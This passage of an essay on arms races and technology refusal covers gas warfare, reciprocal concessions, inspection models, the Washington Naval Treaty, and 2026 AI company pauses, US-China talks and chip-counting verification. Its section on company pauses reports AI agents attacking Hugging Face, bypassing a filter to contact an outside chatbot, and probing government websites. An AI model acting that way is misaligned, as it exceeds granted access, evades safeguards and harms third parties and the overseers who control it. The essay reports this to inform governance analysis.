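| **A people** | Mass killing or enslavement | The Herero of south-western Africa, most of whom died in a German campaign between 1904 and 1908 |
| **A state** | The end of a separate, independent country | East Germany, which joined West Germany in 1990 after its voters backed parties that wanted this |
| **A regime** | New rulers for the same country | The Tokugawa shogunate, which fell in 1868 while Japan stayed independent |
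| **A lead** | Another country becomes richer or stronger | Britain, whose economy the United States overtook in the nineteenth century |

Walzer had the first two in mind. He counted the survival and freedom of political communities among the highest values in international society, and feared a world in which conquerors enslave or massacre entire peoples. He did not think that losing face, losing some territory or making heavy payments to the victor could justify killing innocent people. International law is less clear. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this wording, and the president's casting vote decided it.

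The race argument often moves from the loss of a lead to the destruction of a people without accounting for the uncertain steps between them. Suppose a country that refuses a technology has a 50% chance of losing its lead, a 10% chance of losing its independence if it loses its lead, and a 20% chance of suffering mass killing if it loses its independence. Refusing then carries a 50% risk of losing the lead, a 5% risk of losing independence and a 1% risk of mass killing. A 1% risk of mass killing is still terrible and could justify a good deal, unless the technology itself carries a larger risk of mass death.

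Rulers have a personal reason to confuse their regime's survival with their people's, since they may lose power, and sometimes their lives, if the regime falls. The same motive can lead rulers not to race with rivals, as when the Tokugawa shoguns neglected Japan's defences to keep their own lords weak.

### France's augmented soldiers

France's policy on augmented soldiers limits the technology without refusing it. Augmentation means using drugs, implants or equipment to give soldiers abilities beyond the normal. In January 2020 Florence Parly, the minister for the armed forces, set up an ethics committee of 18 civilian and military members. Its first report, which Pierre Bourgois describes in *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!* (2021), became public on 4 December 2020.

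The committee wanted to prevent abuses without banning augmentation. Bourgois explains that a ban could have damaged France's military capabilities and strategic position because other powers were already developing augmented soldiers. In a speech published by the Ministère des Armées, Parly accepted Iron Man's armour, which a soldier can take off, but not Spider-Man's genetic mutation. France would look for alternatives that do not alter the body, and soldiers would normally have to give informed consent.

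France has nuclear weapons, so augmented soldiers are unlikely to decide whether its people or its state survives. The committee was protecting a military advantage. That can justify letting a volunteer try a drug that helps people stay awake, but not forcing implants on conscripts. Consent is the weak point of the policy, because a soldier may find it hard to say no to a commander. If a rival breaks the limits and gains from it, France will also face pressure to loosen them, for the same reason it gave for not banning augmentation.

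### When the rival makes the same argument

If the need to survive lets one country set aside its ethical objections to a technology, it lets the country's rival do the same. The first country then can't condemn the rival for building the technology or treat that as proof of bad intentions, though governments often do both. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it said American threats endangered its security. Several governments that rely on nuclear weapons for their own security condemned the withdrawal.

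When every side accepts this argument, each can truthfully say after the first step that it is responding to the enemy, as happened with gas in the First World War. Schummer recounts that nearly all the major powers had agreed before the war not to use poison weapons. In August 1914 French troops used tear-gas grenades. Germany responded with irritants, and on 22 April 1915 it released about 168 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, gaining only a small and temporary advantage. Britain used chlorine that September. By the end of the war, factories in seven countries had produced about 150,000 tons of some 48 poisons.

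Fritz Haber, the chemist who ran the German programme, knew that he was starting an arms race that other countries would have to join or lose. He believed that in wartime patriotism replaced ordinary ethics. Chemists in Britain and France could believe the same, and when they acted on that belief, they gave Haber's team a reason to look for a deadlier weapon.

Some supporters of the race argument reply, as Bessent did, that it matters whether the good side wins. It did matter in the war against Nazi Germany. But this reply no longer rests on the need to survive, since a country can survive whether or not it deserves to win.

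Schummer tests weapons research against the philosopher Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could reasonably want everyone to follow. Chemists who want to develop a new poison must therefore ask whether they would allow all other chemists to do the same, including their country's enemies. Schummer thinks no reasonable person could want this, and concludes that the research is wrong.

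Glover distrusted tests of this kind. He pointed out that a state in a nuclear standoff might conclude from one that it should disarm, and that it might be destroyed if it disarmed alone. He also cited the philosopher David Lyons, who had shown that the answer depends on exactly how one describes the rule. For example, a rule against all lying gives a different answer from one that allows lies to save a life.

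Lyons's point suggests a way to meet both concerns. If two countries follow the rule "build the weapon if the rival might build it", both will build, because a rival always might. The rule "build it only if the rival is building it and nothing else would protect us" lets both refrain without leaving either defenceless. They could still race if each mistakenly believed that the other had started, and if both were already building, neither would have to stop first. Even so, a government could want its rival to follow the second rule too.

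## Can refusal be made safe?

To follow the rule "build it only if the rival is building it and nothing else would protect us", a government must be able to find out what its rival is building while it still has time to respond. If it can, it needs very little trust in its rival. Rivals have tried several ways to get this information in time, with mixed results.

### Small steps that invite a reply

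In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the nuclear arms race that did not need a treaty. The United States would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule, and invite the Soviet Union to make one of its own. If Moscow reciprocated, the next step could be larger. If Moscow took advantage, the United States would respond firmly and later try again. No concession should weaken the United States' ability to retaliate, and the Soviets had to be able to verify each one.

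President Kennedy did something close to this in June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before, though, so they might have signed a treaty without his announcement. Mikhail Gorbachev was less successful. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Osgood wanted the early steps to be small so that a country could take them without putting itself in danger, and the Soviet Union lost only some knowledge by halting its tests.

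The political scientist Robert Axelrod found support for returning favours in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner, tit for tat, was also the simplest program. It cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. It won again in a second, larger tournament, although every entrant knew how it worked.

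As in other repeated games, a single misreading can do lasting damage when both players use tit for tat, because each retaliation provokes another. A player can break the cycle by sometimes ignoring a provocation. If each side ignores one in three, a single mistake leads on average to two retaliations before the cycle ends. However, a rival that always cheats will then go unpunished a third of the time.

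### What an aggressor would not give up

Andrew Kydd argued that a concession is informative only if an aggressive state would be less willing to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that any state gains 2 if its rival trusts it. A peaceful state loses 0.1 for each missile it scraps, while an aggressive state loses 0.4 because it plans to use them. An aggressor would scrap up to five missiles to look peaceful, so a cut that small doesn't show that a state is peaceful. A peaceful state would scrap up to 20, so only a cut of between five and 20 would distinguish it from an aggressor. This is a problem for Osgood, because the safest first steps are also the ones an aggressor would be most willing to take.

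In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. An invasion of Western Europe would have depended on those tanks, so a leader planning one would have been very reluctant to withdraw them.

Karl Mueller considers reassurance about AI in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The United States could let American and Chinese companies develop some AI together, or deliberately leave its data centres open to attack, so that China would have less to fear from an American lead. But sharing technology with a suspicious rival strengthens it as well as calming it, and data centres left open to attack are not well protected. Mueller expects rewards to work best when they continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. He also warns that a suspicious rival will believe actions over words, and will usually find some action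 that fits its suspicions.

### Keeping the ability to resume

A state hedges when it refuses to build or deploy a technology but keeps the knowledge, people and equipment needed to start quickly. The United States learned the value of hedging in 1961. It had observed an informal halt to nuclear tests with the Soviet Union and Britain since late 1958. On 1 September 1961 the Soviets began a long series of tests, evidently prepared in secret. The Americans tested underground within two weeks but were not ready for a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962. When the test ban treaty came before the Senate in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the condition that the country keep its weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests.

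To outsiders, the ability to resume looks much like preparation. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium from used reactor fuel and keeps about nine of them in the country. International inspectors assume that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so nine tonnes would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs. Japan says the plutonium is for generating electricity, but China has repeatedly complained about the stockpile.

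A hedge alarms a rival less if it is slow. Suppose two rivals have each stopped 12 months short of a weapon, and each would take three months to notice that the other had restarted. If one cheated, it would finish three months ahead, but its rival would have nine months in which to protest, impose sanctions or prepare a defence. If both had stopped only three months short, the cheat's lead would be the same, but its rival would discover the restart on the day the weapon was ready. Both hedges have to be about equally slow, however, because otherwise one side is already ahead.

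### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states make few agreements because inspection can expose them to attack. Inspectors who look for banned weapons also see other things, such as how well a base is defended, so inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show the inspecting state how to attack. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because without this risk a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look.

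In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. The chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon is λ, in which case everyone finds out. If the work fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. The work costs k, and the weapon is worth G more to the cheat than the punishment it would otherwise face. S is the value that the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is also the most that the cheat can lose if the agreement collapses. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement can hold if

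[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that the cheating is detected, multiplied by the resulting loss. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G and 1 for k, a state with a 10% chance of success in each period will keep the agreement if the other side would detect failed work at least 39% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the required detection rate rises to 94%. A technology that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

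The model implies that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Perfect inspectors would catch a cheat at once, leaving both states where they would have been without an agreement, except that they would have saved money in the meantime. This assumes that the state that kept its word can respond as fast as if it had never signed. It can't if it has dismissed its engineers, which is another reason to hedge.

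Inspections in Iraq in the 1990s could reveal more than weapons programmes. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Refusing an inspection is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it appears, at least when the inspectors' government wants the regime to fall.

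The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, but dropped the idea when they realised they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. They then designed a sensor for the exit of a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the remaining risk acceptable.

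The competitions that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off did not cause all of this spending, because some of the states wanted more weapons regardless of what inspectors might have seen. But it explains why governments that wanted limits often agreed only to those they could check with spies and satellites.

### Technologies with many uses

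Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and inspectors have to tell the two apart. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easy this is and by how widely each is integrated into armies and economies. Integration matters because inspectors who examine a widely used technology can also learn about the parts of the military and economy that use it.

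| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Modest prospects, with spying or restricted inspections. Example: warships |
| **They look alike** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear fuel plants | "Dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites |

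The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they found in the dead zone, and it has no inspections. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions would expose too many military secrets.

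Vaynman and Volpe made these classifications themselves, and only five technologies fall in the dead zone. One of the five is motor vehicles, which few governments probably wanted to limit. Still, the missile case supports their theory well. Early military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads, and a proposed freeze failed in the 1960s. Both superpowers then moved their military missiles into underground silos to protect them, which also made them easy to tell from space rockets. Agreements followed, which better satellites also helped bring about.

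They think AI falls in the dead zone because the same software can serve a bank or an air force, and an inspector who read the code would learn a great deal about both. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they propose that the leading countries and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or special hardware. But a country that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off, and marking military systems would not help if the danger is a superintelligence that a private company builds for ordinary customers. They also suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other countries can often see what a state does, but only after the harm has been done.

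### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large new battleships that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that cancelled most of those ships, stopped new battleship construction for ten years with a few exceptions, and fixed the total tonnage of each fleet.

| | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
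|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The hardest argument was over Japan's share. Its planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender, so they wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which would leave the American fleet only 43% stronger. Japan got 60%, which left the American fleet 67% stronger. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without those bases, either would find it hard to fight near Japan, which partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet.

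The treaty had no inspectors because nobody thought it needed them. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies and journalists could watch. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Small violations were harder to see. Italy later built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit, but these made little difference to the naval balance.

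Talks on armies and air forces failed in the same period. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could make bombers. Inspectors could have checked both, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to let inspectors in because its military stocks had run low. The head of the Admiralty worried that exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" would make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

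Navies kept competing in the areas the treaty left open. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but didn't cap the number of cruisers, so navies built many of that size until another treaty limited them in 1930. The United States and Japan also each converted two unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. The treaty therefore restrained the battleships that admirals prized most, but it helped the development of carriers, which went on to decide the Pacific war.

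Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, as the terms allowed, and the treaty's limits ended two years later. In November 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons, behind screens that hid her true size from Britain and the United States. Even a battleship, then, was not always easy to monitor. But the treaty ended openly, because Japan's naval hardliners had gained power at home and no longer wanted the limits. Inspection cannot prevent a political change like that, but the two years' notice gave the other side time to respond. The Americans began a new battleship in October 1937 and put her into service in April 1941, eight months before the *Yamato*.

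The uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can also help enemies reach an agreement, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*.

### Pauses at AI companies

Companies rather than governments made the main AI refusals of 2026. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its unilateral refusal became conditional on its own position in the race rather than on its rivals' restraint. If every company followed this rule, only the leader would ever pause, and no company would pause if the top three were within a few weeks of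 each other.

The pauses that did happen followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that had bypassed a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

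These pauses show that a company in a close race can stop for weeks when its own systems frighten it. They would not have reassured a rival much, because neither company asked for anything in return and a competitor can't tell whether a quiet laboratory has paused.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, which is the kind of exchange Osgood had in mind. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could similarly use a third party that sees each side's secrets but reports only whether each is keeping its word. This works only if both sides trust the third party. An American evaluator might reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but it probably wouldn't reassure Beijing about either company.

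Amodei's essay offered China much less. Qi reported that, besides tighter chip controls, Amodei wanted a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. The proposal fails as a signal of good intentions, because an American who cared only about keeping China behind would have proposed the same thing.

One precedent is the United States' 1946 proposal that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers did agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, after each had become able to destroy the other.

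### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and each government published a record of the meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both records, which include a dialogue about risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

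Neither text limits what anyone may build. The incident channel could still be useful, because the two governments might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said that if runaway AI agents got into one country's infrastructure, it is unclear how the other would prove it had not sent them. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Washington announced that accord four days before the next summit. It commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising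 "closed, exclusive groupings".

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods is a sensible early step, since a country can do so without giving away much of its lead. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

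China's account is broader than Bessent's and describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This account does not specifically mention military decisions. No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

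Even a written promise of human involvement would be hard to check. The difference between a weapon that needs human approval and one that does not may be a single software setting. Such a promise would also leave open how much a human has to do. An officer who has to approve 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

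Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be, when they would start or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he repeated that whoever wins the race wins. In an interview described in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent said that keeping humans involved had nothing to do with competition, and that in the race itself "we must stay ahead". So the American government treats the military promise as compatible with racing at full speed. By the earlier test, the promise shows little about whether either side would accept a limit on AI itself.

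| Step in 2026 | What it commits anyone to | Whether a rival can check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's new policy (February)** | No pause unless it has a significant lead | Barely, because rivals can't see its unreleased models |
| **Company pauses (August and September)** | Nothing lasting, since each company decides when to resume | No |
| **Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (September)** | Giving outsiders access | Partly, if the evaluators can report what they find |
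| **US-China incident channel (September)** | Setting up the channel | Its existence, but not whether the other side reports everything |
| **Human control of military AI (November)** | Human involvement in major military actions, in the American account | No |
| **Joint guardrails (November)** | Nothing specific yet | There is nothing to check |

### Counting chips

Hardware offers the best hope of verifying compliance with a limit on AI. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on making nuclear bomb material is easier to inspect than a ban on assembling bombs, because the material comes from a few large plants, while assembly can happen in any military workshop. Advanced AI has a similar bottleneck. Software is easy to hide, but training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make these chips, and the buildings where the models are trained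 use as much electricity as a town. Satellites can find many of these buildings, and inspectors could count the chips inside.

Counting chips does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An inspector who read the code to find out would see the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to protect. A device like the missile sensor of 1987 might avoid this by reporting only whether a large group of chips had worked together on one long training run. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, although some agreements would first need a lot of investment in equipment. No government has yet tried such a system on a rival's data centres, so nobody knows how well it would work against a determined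 cheat.

A small stock of hidden chips can become dangerous within a few years, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips running for a year, and a country has hidden 2,000. Those chips would need 50 years, long enough for the other side to ignore them. But if the computing needed falls to a third each year, they could do the job in a single year after about three and a half years of progress. A fixed limit on computing would therefore give a few years of safety. To extend that period, the two sides would have to keep lowering the limit or get better at finding hidden chips.
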